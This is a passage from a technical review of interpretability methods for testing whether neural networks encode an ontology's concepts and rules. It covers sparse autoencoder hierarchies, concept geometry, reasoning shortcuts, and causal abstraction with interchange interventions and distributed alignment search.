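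Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, studied SAEs trained on the states of image models. They had no fixed ontology, so they linked features that tend to be active together and then judged the resulting hierarchy. For example, they checked whether child features are more specific than their parents, and whether the activations of parents and children rise together.

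A standard Top-K SAE already contained sensible groups, but almost all the hierarchies had only two levels. An SAE trained with several nested levels of sparsity was the exception, with 1,147 of its 3,341 linked features at the third level or deeper. Grandien and colleagues also found a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent feature stays active but weakens as the child's activation grows. Checking only whether features are on or off would miss this.

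Building the hierarchy into the SAE doesn't guarantee meaningful concepts. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave each general "parent" feature its own small SAE of "child" features, which runs only when the parent is active. On text, this improved reconstruction and produced readable groups, such as engagement and divorce under marriage. On images, Grandien and colleagues found that the child features in this design were almost never more specific than their parents. This doesn't refute the result on text, because the data were different, but it shows that a child feature can be active only when its parent is without being a kind of it.

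Even a coherent group may not match the ontology. One SAE placed both swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool", probably because the image model had learned from captions.

### Hierarchy as geometry

Is-a links might also appear in the directions that represent concepts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for these links in a language model's final layer. The model gives each token y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the model's last state and γ(y) is the token's output vector. These probabilities don't determine the coordinates, so angles between concepts, like distances, depend on which coordinates are used.

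Park and colleagues chose coordinates in which concepts that can vary freely, such as a word's language and its gender, should be perpendicular. They estimated them by *whitening* the output vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average γ).

This makes the vectors vary equally in every direction. The ordinary dot product in these coordinates is their *causal inner product*.

Their prediction follows from what a direction for "animal" ought to do. Adding it to the state should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. The change in the odds between two words depends on the dot product of the animal vector with the difference between the words' vectors. All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector. If ℓ(c) is the vector for concept c, this gives

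ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(bird)) = 0 and ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0.

The vector for "mammal" is thus the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular step.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector from 80% of its words, and the remaining words projected onto it about as predicted. The step from a category to its parent was also nearly perpendicular to the step from the parent to the grandparent.

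The right angles are weak evidence, however, because whitening can produce them for any categories. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates this with six tokens whose vectors are perpendicular after whitening. Call the first three "bleggs" and the first one a "lant". If each vector has length 1 and a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, then blegg · lant and blegg · blegg are both 1/3. It follows that blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0, as the theory predicts, although the categories are meaningless. (The critique adds the vectors where it should average them, which would give −2, but averaging is what Park and colleagues' definition requires.)

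A real model has more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. But two random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that is typically about 0.02. The critique found the same pattern for nonsense categories and for random, untrained output vectors. Words for joy also appeared unrelated to sadness, although one would expect them to point in the opposite direction.

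The held-out words are better evidence, because if the vectors were random, these words would not be expected to project onto a direction estimated from other words. Park and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that the output vectors encode category membership, but the right angles add little support for the hierarchy. The same doubt applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which used the same inner product and found similar right angles for families of languages.

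*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found better evidence of a hierarchy. In both language models and older word vectors, the directions of greatest variation separate WordNet's broad categories first, then finer ones. The paper derives this pattern from how often words occur near one another, without needing exact right angles. The hierarchy is real, but it could be a by-product of word statistics, and finding it doesn't show that the model reasons with it.

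### Reading and changing a concept's parent

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested more directly whether the model uses the hierarchy, and did so in the middle layers. They fitted a linear map from the state for a child, such as Tokyo, to a later state for its parent, Japan, then reversed the map to get a direction for each parent. They measured *accuracy* as the share of children whose state has its largest dot product with the correct parent's direction. To measure *causality*, they subtracted the original parent's direction from the state, added another parent's, and counted how often the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the original one.

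They fitted the map on some branches of each hierarchy and tested it on others. For locations, they used Europe, the Americas and Oceania for fitting, and Asia and Africa for testing. Only the map is fully held out, though, since the direction for Japan has to come from examples of places in Japan. They also kept only relations that the models already answered correctly. Each cell gives accuracy, then causality:

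| Model | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

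Shuffling the parent labels in the test reduced accuracy to below 0.02. On Llama 3.1 8B, random directions of the same length gave a causality of 0.0014, compared with an average of 0.56 for the fitted directions. The directions are therefore specific to particular parents. But a parent that is easy to read from the model's states can still be hard to change. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, accuracy is 0.80 but causality is only 0.12.

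Sakata and colleagues also checked whether changing a direct parent changes the higher levels to match. If Tokyo's country becomes France, its continent should become Europe. For locations in Llama 3.1 8B, such edits changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. If these figures cover the same places, at least 33% of the places moved to a new continent while the model still preferred their old country. The edits often moved the answers towards the right part of the hierarchy without keeping them consistent with one another.

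### Do the results conflict?

The failures with SAEs are compatible with the successes with fitted directions. A linear probe read the first letter from the Gemma states with 95.8% accuracy, so the states contained the information even though single SAE features rarely matched a letter. Sakata and colleagues used labels to find their directions, as a probe does, while Zhang and colleagues chose among features that an SAE had learned without labels.

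The studies also set different standards. Sakata and colleagues' method counts as accurate if it ranks the correct parent first. It doesn't have to draw a boundary around each concept, so it can succeed without one concept's region lying inside another's. The levels don't have to agree either. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly placed dolphins under cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but placed cetaceans under fish. If accuracy averages 0.70 per link and errors are independent, at most about a third of three-link chains would be entirely correct.

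Subject matter explains less of the difference, because although Zhang and colleagues studied mostly spelling, their word lists also failed to nest in most cases. A fairer comparison would set a threshold for each of Sakata and colleagues' directions and count how often the resulting regions nest on the same inputs. Anyone who builds a map from labelled directions can run this test, using random parts of each larger concept as a control.

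### When the context changes the hierarchy

All these tests treat the arrangement of concepts as a fixed property of the network. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, showed that a prompt can replace it. They told language models that the days of the week now came in a different order, and recorded the state at the end of the prompt. They measured the distances between the days' average states and computed the rank correlation of these with the distances each order predicts. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the normal one.

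The prompt could also replace the weekdays' usual ring with a tree by defining some days as the parents of others. The states then grouped by their level in the tree, with a correlation of 0.67. In a similar tree of arbitrary words, words at the same level clustered together, so parents and children were the farthest apart of all pairs. A test that checks whether children lie near their parents would have missed this hierarchy.

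The models also used the new order. When David and Fomin replaced the state for one day with the state for another, the large Gemma model named the day that came after the substitute. In every case they tested, it used the new order when the prompt declared one and the normal order otherwise. Smaller models often kept the normal order or formed only a rough version of the new one. It is still unclear whether the large models build a new arrangement or rework a stored one.

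A map can therefore stay right about individual concepts while becoming wrong about their relations. In this experiment, the substituted state carried the identity of the day, and the prompt determined which day came next. The position in the prompt also mattered. The state at the day's name still reflected the normal order, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. So a claim that a map preserves a hierarchy applies only to the kinds of prompt and the positions tested.

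## Checking the ontology's rules against the network

Besides is-a links, an ontology has other rules, such as exclusions, and a researcher also needs to test whether the network satisfies all the rules together. To do this, the researcher must define what it means for a network, which contains only numbers, to satisfy a rule.

### From states to possible situations

In logic, an *interpretation* assigns true or false to each basic statement. It is a *model* of a set of rules if it makes every rule true. The statements "it is a cat", "it is a dog" and "it is an animal" have eight interpretations. If the rules are that cats and dogs are animals and that nothing is both a cat and a dog, only four of these are models: a cat, a dog, some other animal, and no animal.

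d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, connect networks to interpretations through three choices:

1. The *encoding map* sends each network state to a set of interpretations. It is a set because a state may leave some statements open.
2. Only some states count. In an ordinary layered network, these are the pairs of inputs and outputs. In a network that feeds its outputs back into itself, they are the states it settles into or keeps cycling through.
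3. The *aggregation function* combines the sets from all these states into a single set, M_N. It takes their union if each state describes a complete situation, and their intersection if each state supplies one piece of a larger picture.

One of their examples is a network with two units, A and B, that always ends up alternating between the states (1, 1) and (0, 0). If 1 means true, the union contains the interpretations in which A and B are both true or both false, which are exactly the models of "A if and only if B". The intersection would be empty, because A and B can't be both true and both false in the same interpretation.

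Let M_L be the set of models of the rules. The network is a *neural model* of the rules if M_N is a nonempty subset of M_L. A neural model is a *semantic encoding* of the rules if it satisfies only what follows from them, which in practice means that M_N = M_L.

A network that never recognises an animal is a neural model of the three animal rules, because the rules allow there to be no animals. It isn't a semantic encoding, because it also satisfies "nothing is an animal", which doesn't follow from the rules. The choice of inputs can cause the same failure. If the test pictures show only cats and dogs, even a perfect network will satisfy "every animal is a cat or a dog". The stricter test therefore needs inputs for every situation the rules allow.

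The 13-variable network passes the stricter test. Its rule is that the answer C is "yes" exactly when B1 and B2 agree. That rule has four models, and the sixteen inputs produce all four. The result depends on the encoding map. D'Avila Garcez and Odense want to restrict which maps are allowed, because an arbitrary map could make any network satisfy any rules.

### Scoring a near miss

Trained networks often satisfy rules only approximately. A *fidelity measure* scores a network from 0 to 1, giving 1 only to neural models. The crudest version gives neural models 1 and every other network 0, though the paper prints these two values in reverse. A more useful version treats the outputs as probabilities and computes the chance that an interpretation drawn from them is a model of the rules.

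Suppose three outputs, Y1, Y2 and Y3, have the values 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and the rule is that exactly one of them is true. If they are independent, the calculation is:

| Interpretation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only Y1 is true | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128 |
| Only Y2 is true | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288 |
| Only Y3 is true | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048 |
| Exactly one is true | 0.464 |

d'Avila Garcez and Odense use the same outputs with a different rule, "Y1 and Y2 but not Y3", which scores 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192.

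Rounding the outputs would hide the problem, since only Y2 is above 0.5 and the rounded values obey the rule. The fidelity score is 0.464 because it accounts for the uncertainty in the outputs, which give a 0.192 chance that none of the three is true and a 0.344 chance that two or more are.

The score depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the three statements can depend on one another, the same outputs are compatible with any score from 0 to 0.9. A score of 1 is impossible because the outputs add up to 1.2, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive options can't add up to more than 1. Many classifiers end in a softmax layer, which makes the outputs add up to 1 so that they can represent a single choice among the options. Such a network obeys the "exactly one" rule by design, so a perfect score on that rule is not evidence of what it learned.

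Another version of the measure uses fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth. The rule scores 0.6 if "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger, but about 0.41 if "and" multiplies the values instead. So fidelity scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the measure.

### Perfect scores with the wrong meanings

Even a perfect score leaves open what the symbols mean. In the 13-variable network, B1 and B2 are true when their pairs are the "same". Suppose someone reads both variables the other way round, so that each is true when its pair is "different":

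| Pair 1-2 | Pair 3-4 | B1, B2 read as "same" | B1, B2 read as "different" | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | true, true | false, false | yes |
| different | same | false, true | true, false | no |
| same | different | true, false | false, true | no |
| different | different | false, false | true, true | yes |

B1 and B2 agree in the first and last rows under both readings, so the rule holds in all four cases. The two readings also produce the same set of four interpretations. Both are semantic encodings of the rule, and no fidelity measure that compares M_N with the rule's models can distinguish them. Changing B1 inside the network doesn't distinguish them either, because the answer should switch under both readings.

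Only evidence from the inputs can show which reading is correct. In the input 1, 1, 0, 0, the values in each pair are equal, so a variable that means "same" must be true, but the second reading makes it false. If someone reversed only one of the variables, the rule would fail in all four cases, so this evidence wouldn't be needed.

### Counting the relabellings

Researchers have studied this problem mainly in *neuro-symbolic* networks, in which a neural part identifies concepts in the input and fixed rules turn them into an answer. Training usually checks only the answer, so a network can satisfy the rules and answer correctly while getting the concepts wrong, which is called a *reasoning shortcut*.

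*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. If its network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows passing red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on in an emergency even when there are pedestrians on the road.

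To count the shortcuts, let g be the true combination of concepts in an input and β(g) the answer that the rules give for it. A *concept remapping* α sends each true combination to the combination that the network reports. It preserves the answers if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is one less than the number of such remappings, because one remapping is correct. If the training data cover every combination and M combinations lead to the same answer, a remapping can send each of them to any of the M, which gives Mᴹ possibilities for that answer.

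In the running example, two combinations lead to "yes" and two to "no", so there are 2² × 2² = 16 remappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. The "different" reading is one of these shortcuts. Another maps both "yes" combinations to "same, same" and both "no" combinations to "different, same", which loses half the information. For the car's two concepts, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so there are 1 × 3³ = 27 remappings. If the answer is whether an odd number of three bits are 1, there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings.

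This count covers only remappings that always send the same combination to the same place. A network can also mix several of these at random, but Marconato and colleagues report a proof that, for many ways of building rules into a network, a count of zero shortcuts rules out the mixtures too.

Testing whether pairs of concepts can be swapped misses some of the relabellings that an ontology's rules allow. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with three concepts in a circle, where the rules specify only which one follows which. Swapping any two labels breaks a rule, but moving all three one place round the circle breaks none. Similarly, rules that specify only which day follows which allow seven labellings of the week.

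Checking whether any alternative exists is hard in the worst case, but an automated search is often practical. Takemura and colleagues' search took less than 0.6 seconds on each of eight benchmark tasks, although it stopped counting at 10,000 alternatives.

### What narrows the choice

Marconato and colleagues also give an example with handwritten digits. A network reads each digit separately and learns only that 4 and 5 add up to 9, and that 3 and 2 add up to 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. There are ten ways to get the first sum and six ways to get the second, so 60 readings of the four digits fit, and 59 of them are wrong. Extra evidence reduces the number:

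| Evidence added to the two sums | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| A label for 5 | 6 |
| Labels for 5 and 3 | 1 |
| The sum 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| The sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |
| Whether the first digit in each pair is larger | 15 |
| The products 20 and 6 | 4 |
| The products and the comparisons | 1 |

Reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 changes neither the sum nor the product, and the same is true of 2 and 3. Marconato and colleagues are therefore mistaken, for these two pairs, in stating that sums and products together leave only the correct reading. A comparison rules out both swaps because its result depends on the order of the digits. Extra tasks therefore help most when they distinguish concepts that the existing rules treat alike.

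*Architectural separation* means that the network reads each object independently of the others. In the running example, it reduces the 16 remappings to two, the correct one and the one that reverses both variables. A single label then rules out the reversed one. Without separation, each labelled combination only halves the number of remappings, so all four combinations need labels.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) measured how often trained networks learn these shortcuts. For each of three ways of building in rules, it collected 30 networks with nearly perfect answers on two tasks whose training data covered every combination. All the networks had learned shortcuts on the three-bit task, as had 83% to 100% on digit addition, depending on the method. Separation reduced the figure to 0% in every case. This fits the counts, because flipping all three bits changes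 whether an odd number of them are 1. If a network reads every digit in the same way, sums such as 4 + 4 = 8 determine what each digit must be.

Separation was not enough when combinations were missing. In another task, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, and each pair was either all even or all odd. The separated networks scored 85% to 99% on the sums but less than 1% on the digits themselves. (These are F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and misses.)

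Labels for some of the digits raised the digit score to 21.5% with one method and made almost no difference with the other two. Combining the labels with a training term that encourages the network to use all the digits gave scores of 42%, 88% and 99%. A handful of labels in the wrong places may rule out few of the remaining alternatives, which is a reason to count those alternatives first.

Training on extra tasks had the largest effect in this study. On a small set of digit pairs, networks trained on sums alone scored 0% on the digits, and those trained on products alone scored 38% to 78%. Networks trained on both scored 98% to nearly 100%.

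Larger rule sets can need far more labels. Takemura and colleagues used a few synthetic examples to represent a driving task with 21 concepts, and found at least 10,000 alternatives to the intended reading. Their repair procedure had to fix the meanings of all 21 concepts before that reading was the only one left.

### Networks trained without rules

Most networks that someone might want to map were trained without explicit rules. Takemura and colleagues exclude such networks from their analysis, and Marconato and colleagues expect the theory will need extending before it covers large general-purpose models.

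The number of ways to relabel the concepts and keep a set of rules true depends on the rules and on which combinations of concepts appear in the inputs, not on how the network was trained. If the only evidence for a map is that the rules hold, that evidence supports all of these relabellings equally.

This is a particular danger when a researcher fits the map by training it to satisfy the ontology's rules. The map then works like the concept-reading part of a neuro-symbolic network and can take the same shortcuts. A map fitted only to labelled examples is less at risk because the labels tie its concepts to the inputs, and the rules can serve as a held-out test.

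The measured frequencies apply only to networks that learn solely from fixed rules and correct answers. Other kinds of training could lead to better concepts. Marconato and colleagues think training on huge numbers of captioned images probably forces a model to separate basic concepts such as colour and shape, but they also cite studies in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts.

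When the rules aren't fixed, the network has to learn them as well as the concepts. Marconato and colleagues call it a *joint reasoning shortcut* when the answers are right but the concepts, the learned rules or both are wrong. These can vastly outnumber ordinary shortcuts, and concept labels don't remove them all.

For example, suppose a network must say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training data never include an even digit followed by an odd one. If it represents odd as 1 and even as 0, it can subtract the second value from the first and get every training answer right. On the missing combination, the result is −1 instead of 1. Both concepts are correct, but the network's rule for combining them is wrong.

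## Testing the map by swapping internal states

To find out whether a network uses a concept, a researcher has to change part of the network's state and see whether the output changes as the map predicts. Probes and an ontology's rules cannot show this. *Causal abstraction* is the theory of which changes to make and what effects they should have.

### Two causal models and a translation

The theory treats both the network and its symbolic description as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. In the running example, the network has 13 variables and the circuit has seven: the four inputs, B1, B2 and the answer C. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. If someone sets B2 to true, B2 stops depending on the third and fourth inputs, but C still depends on B2.

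The map between the models has two parts. A *partition* gives each symbolic variable its own group of units and puts the rest in a leftover group. In the map given earlier, B1 gets H1 and H2, B2 gets H3 and H4, C gets Y, and K1 to K4 are left over. Each variable also has a *value map*, which translates the numbers in its group into a symbolic value. For example, H1 = H2 = 0 means B1 is true.

The circuit is an abstraction of the network if the commuting square also holds under interventions, so that intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

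m(Nᵢ(x)) = Sᵢ*(m(x)).

Here x is an input and m is the translation. Nᵢ is the network under an intervention i on whole groups of units, and Sᵢ* is the circuit under the matching intervention i*. The equation must hold for every x and every such i.

*Causal Abstraction* proves that any map of this kind amounts to three simplifications. In the running example, the first drops K1 to K4 and lets Y depend directly on the H units. The second merges H1 and H2 into one variable with the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The third merges (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the single value "different".

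The pair (1, 1) is missing because no input produces it. Someone could still set H1 and H2 to 1 by hand on an input where pair 3-4 is "same". Since H1 equals H2, the value map as first stated would make both pairs "same" and predict "yes". But the output sum is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network outputs "no". Value maps therefore need to cover only values that some input produces, and researchers usually get such values by copying them from another run.

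### A swap worked by hand

An *interchange intervention*, or swap test, uses two inputs. The network first processes the source, and the researcher records the numbers in one group of units. The network then processes the base with those numbers in place of its own. Take 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base and 0, 1, 0, 0 as the source, and swap the group for B1:

| Run | H1, H2 | H3, H4 | K1, K2, K3, K4 | Sum before the last ReLU | Answer |
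|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with the source's H1 and H2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | yes |

In the circuit, the base makes B1 true and B2 false, so C is "no". The source makes B1 false. Copying that value into the base makes B1 and B2 agree, so C becomes "yes". The network's answer also becomes "yes" after the matching swap. Both original answers were "no", so the swap can't have simply carried over the source's answer.

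*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps in which the network's answer matches the circuit's. With 16 inputs, there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source inputs. The next table gives the IIA for four ways of locating B1. K5 is an extra unit that computes the same number as K3 but has no connection to the output.

| Units assigned to B1 | Accuracy of a probe on those units | IIA, all swaps | IIA, swaps that should change the answer |
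|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| H1 alone | 75% | 68.75% | 50% |
| K3 | 100% | 62.5% | 25% |
| K5 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Swapping K5 does nothing, but it still scores 50% because in half the pairs the answer shouldn't change, since the base and source have the same value of B1. The last column leaves those pairs out, so it is worth reporting alongside the overall score.

The probe on H1 is right for three of the four possible pairs. It fails only on 0, 1, where H1 is 0 although the values differ. This mismatch also causes most of the failed swaps. When the source's pair is 0, 1, the swap copies a 0 into the base's H1, and the network then treats the pair as "different" only if the base already had H2 = 1.

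Holding K3 at zero never changes an answer on these inputs, but K3 still scores above 50% because copying a 1 into it sometimes changes the answer. If pair 1-2 is "same" and pair 3-4 is "different" in the base, the copied 1 lowers the output sum from 0.01 to −0.98 and changes the answer to "yes", which happens to match the circuit's prediction. No ordinary input produces that combination of K values, so an intermediate score is poor evidence that the network relies on the unit in normal use.

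A complete test also swaps B2 alone, and swaps both variables at once from two different sources. The network in the running example passes all 4,096 double swaps. The larger hand-built network in *Causal Abstraction* compares shapes and has 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 single swaps for each variable and 531,441 double swaps. The paper reports a computer check confirming that the circuit holds in every case.

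When base and source are always the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy. Because IIA is an average, it can be high despite a few serious failures, and some versions of the theory use the largest error instead. Even with a perfect score, the network may not implement the proposed algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes alignment with the algorithm as necessary but not sufficient.

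### When no group of units fits

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of research "what-then-where" because it begins with a proposed algorithm and then looks for that algorithm's variables in the network. Searching group by group is slow because a layer of 16 units can be divided among B1, B2 and the leftover group in about 43 million ways. All of these divisions may fail if the variables share units, as they often do in trained networks.

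*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that determines whether two facts are both true. Two units store the facts along axes tilted by 20 degrees, in the opposite direction from the earlier example. The units hold 0.94 and 0.34 if only the first fact is true, −0.34 and 0.94 if only the second is, and 0.60 and 1.28 if both are. The network adds the units, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive.

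Suppose only the second fact is true in the base, and both are true in the source. Copying the first fact from the source should make the answer "true". But if we copy the first unit, the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". The swap works if we rotate the coordinates first. The first new coordinate is 0.94 times the first unit plus 0.34 times the second, and it equals 1 when the first fact is true and 0 otherwise. Copying that coordinate and rotating back gives unit values of 0.60 and 1.28, so the result is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which means "true".

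Of the 16 possible swaps of the first unit, this is the only one that fails. The wrong coordinates therefore have an IIA of 93.75%, and someone could easily mistake them for a correct map with a little noise.

### Distributed alignment search

*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds the rotation by training. It has five steps:

1. Write the symbolic model, then choose a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
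2. Make a set of training swaps. Each has a base, one or more sources, the variables to swap and the answer that the symbolic model gives after the swap.
3. Run the network on the base and the source, rotate both states, copy the variable's coordinates from source to base, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Compare the network's output with the symbolic model's answer, and adjust the rotation to make that answer more probable. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over the training swaps.
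5. Freeze the rotation and measure IIA on new swaps.

For a single variable, step 3 changes the base state to

h′ = h_b + Q(Qᵀh_s − Qᵀh_b),

where h_b and h_s are the states for the base and the source, and the columns of Q are the perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that the rotation assigns to the variable. The part of the base state outside those directions stays the same.

A rotation keeps all distances and angles, but DAS also works with other invertible changes of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this more general form, with an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect the output. The original version of DAS required trying different numbers of dimensions by hand. A later version, Boundless DAS, learns this number by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how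 much of it comes from the source (*Interpretability at Scale* (2023)).

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks trained on the running example's task, with random vectors as the objects to compare. These networks answered every test question correctly. The researchers tested three symbolic models, and the next table gives the best IIA each model reached in any setting.

| Variables in the symbolic model | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
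|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is the same | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the first pair is the same | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

By the first layer, the networks had computed the two relations and no longer kept the first object's identity in a form that could be swapped. The fall in later layers probably means the networks had begun to combine the relations into an answer.

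Without a rotation, the best score for the two relations was 0.73. A brute-force search found only 0.60 because it tried only groups of neighbouring units, so it is a weak baseline. But even 0.73 is far below 1.00.

The second experiment concerns an is-a link. A version of the language model BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because a taxi is a kind of car, while a negation reverses the direction. DAS found a perfect match in layer 9 for a model with two variables: whether the first word entails the second, and whether the sentences contain a negation. (The brute-force scores printed for this experiment are identical to those for the equality task, so they are probably a copying error.)

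Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the entailment variable. Using it to swap the identity of a single word gave an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so the subspace stored the two words, and the network still had to work out the relation between them. The same check on the equality network gave 0.51, so that subspace stored the relation instead of the objects. This check is needed for any subspace found for a relation in an ontology, because a subspace that only stores the related items can also give a perfect IIA for the relation.

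### What a held-out swap test requires

DAS trains on swap tests, so its map can only be tested on new swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues published scores for the training swaps, although they also made separate test sets. This matters little for the equality task, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise 640,000 training swaps. But a rotation of BERT's 768 dimensions has 294,528 adjustable numbers, and the two-variable model had only 24,000 training swaps, so its perfect scores need to be confirmed on new swaps.

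It is better to split the inputs into training and test groups before pairing them than to split the swaps at random, because each input appears in many swaps. With 100 inputs there are 10,000 swaps, and if a random 80% go into training, almost every test swap will use a base and a source that also appear in DAS's training swaps. Holding out 20 inputs leaves 6,400 swaps for training and 400 for testing, and the researcher discards the 3,200 that mix the two groups. If the map is supposed to cover new words or sentence templates, the test inputs also need to include words or templates that don't appear in training.

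Choosing the layer and number of dimensions is also part of the fitting, so it needs a third set of inputs. The test should usually include only inputs that the network answers correctly without a swap. Otherwise, a failure might come from an error in the network rather than in the map.

The most demanding test uses a kind of swap that the map was not trained on. For example, a map trained by swapping B1 and B2 separately could be tested by swapping both at once, or a map trained on one task could be tested with swaps on another. Geiger and colleagues warn that a variable may exist only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it, and that this risk grows as search methods become more powerful. Methods for predicting behaviour on new inputs are part of deciding whether to accept a map.

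### Months, weekdays and ordinary addition

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) includes swaps between tasks. It examines how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months as a circle, so it might find the answer by moving six places around the circle. Or it might add 6 to 8, the number for August, to get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

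Feucht and colleagues trained DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. For the first three, the variables were the starting point, the offset and the answer. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last word of the prompt, just before a block of units in layer 18, IIA was above 95% for both the starting point and the offset. After that block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while IIA for the answer reached 100%. The model therefore seems to combine the starting point and the offset in that block.

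These scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the number of dimensions that did best on the test swaps. Q could also overfit, because it has more than 30,000 numbers and the weekday task has only 98 combinations of day and offset.

The swaps between tasks are better evidence because DAS hadn't trained on them. When Feucht and colleagues copied the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on all three cyclic tasks, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without a swap. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum should make the model answer 14. It did so in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and it never answered with a month.

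The second kind of swap can also separate the two explanations. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would share a position on the circle, but after the swap the model gave different numbers for them. Even when the model had answered a months question incorrectly, the swap produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", it could produce 30. In those cases, the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the result to a month.

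Probes found the circle of months at the last word only from about layer 22, well after the addition. Just after the layer 18 block, the model uses a number that can exceed 12, so a map that assigned one of 12 months to that state would miss this variable.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 units, about 0.2% of the units in that block. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other units in the block to zero reduced it only to 86%. The study covers one model and only questions that require counting forwards.

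### Sorting inputs by where the map holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that a map is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, also from May 2026, give a method for telling these apart:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for the symbolic variable, for example with DAS.
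3. Try every pair of inputs, and link two inputs if swapping works in both directions. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group, and test the map on the inputs it selects.

The fourth step is necessary because the third chooses inputs by their test results.

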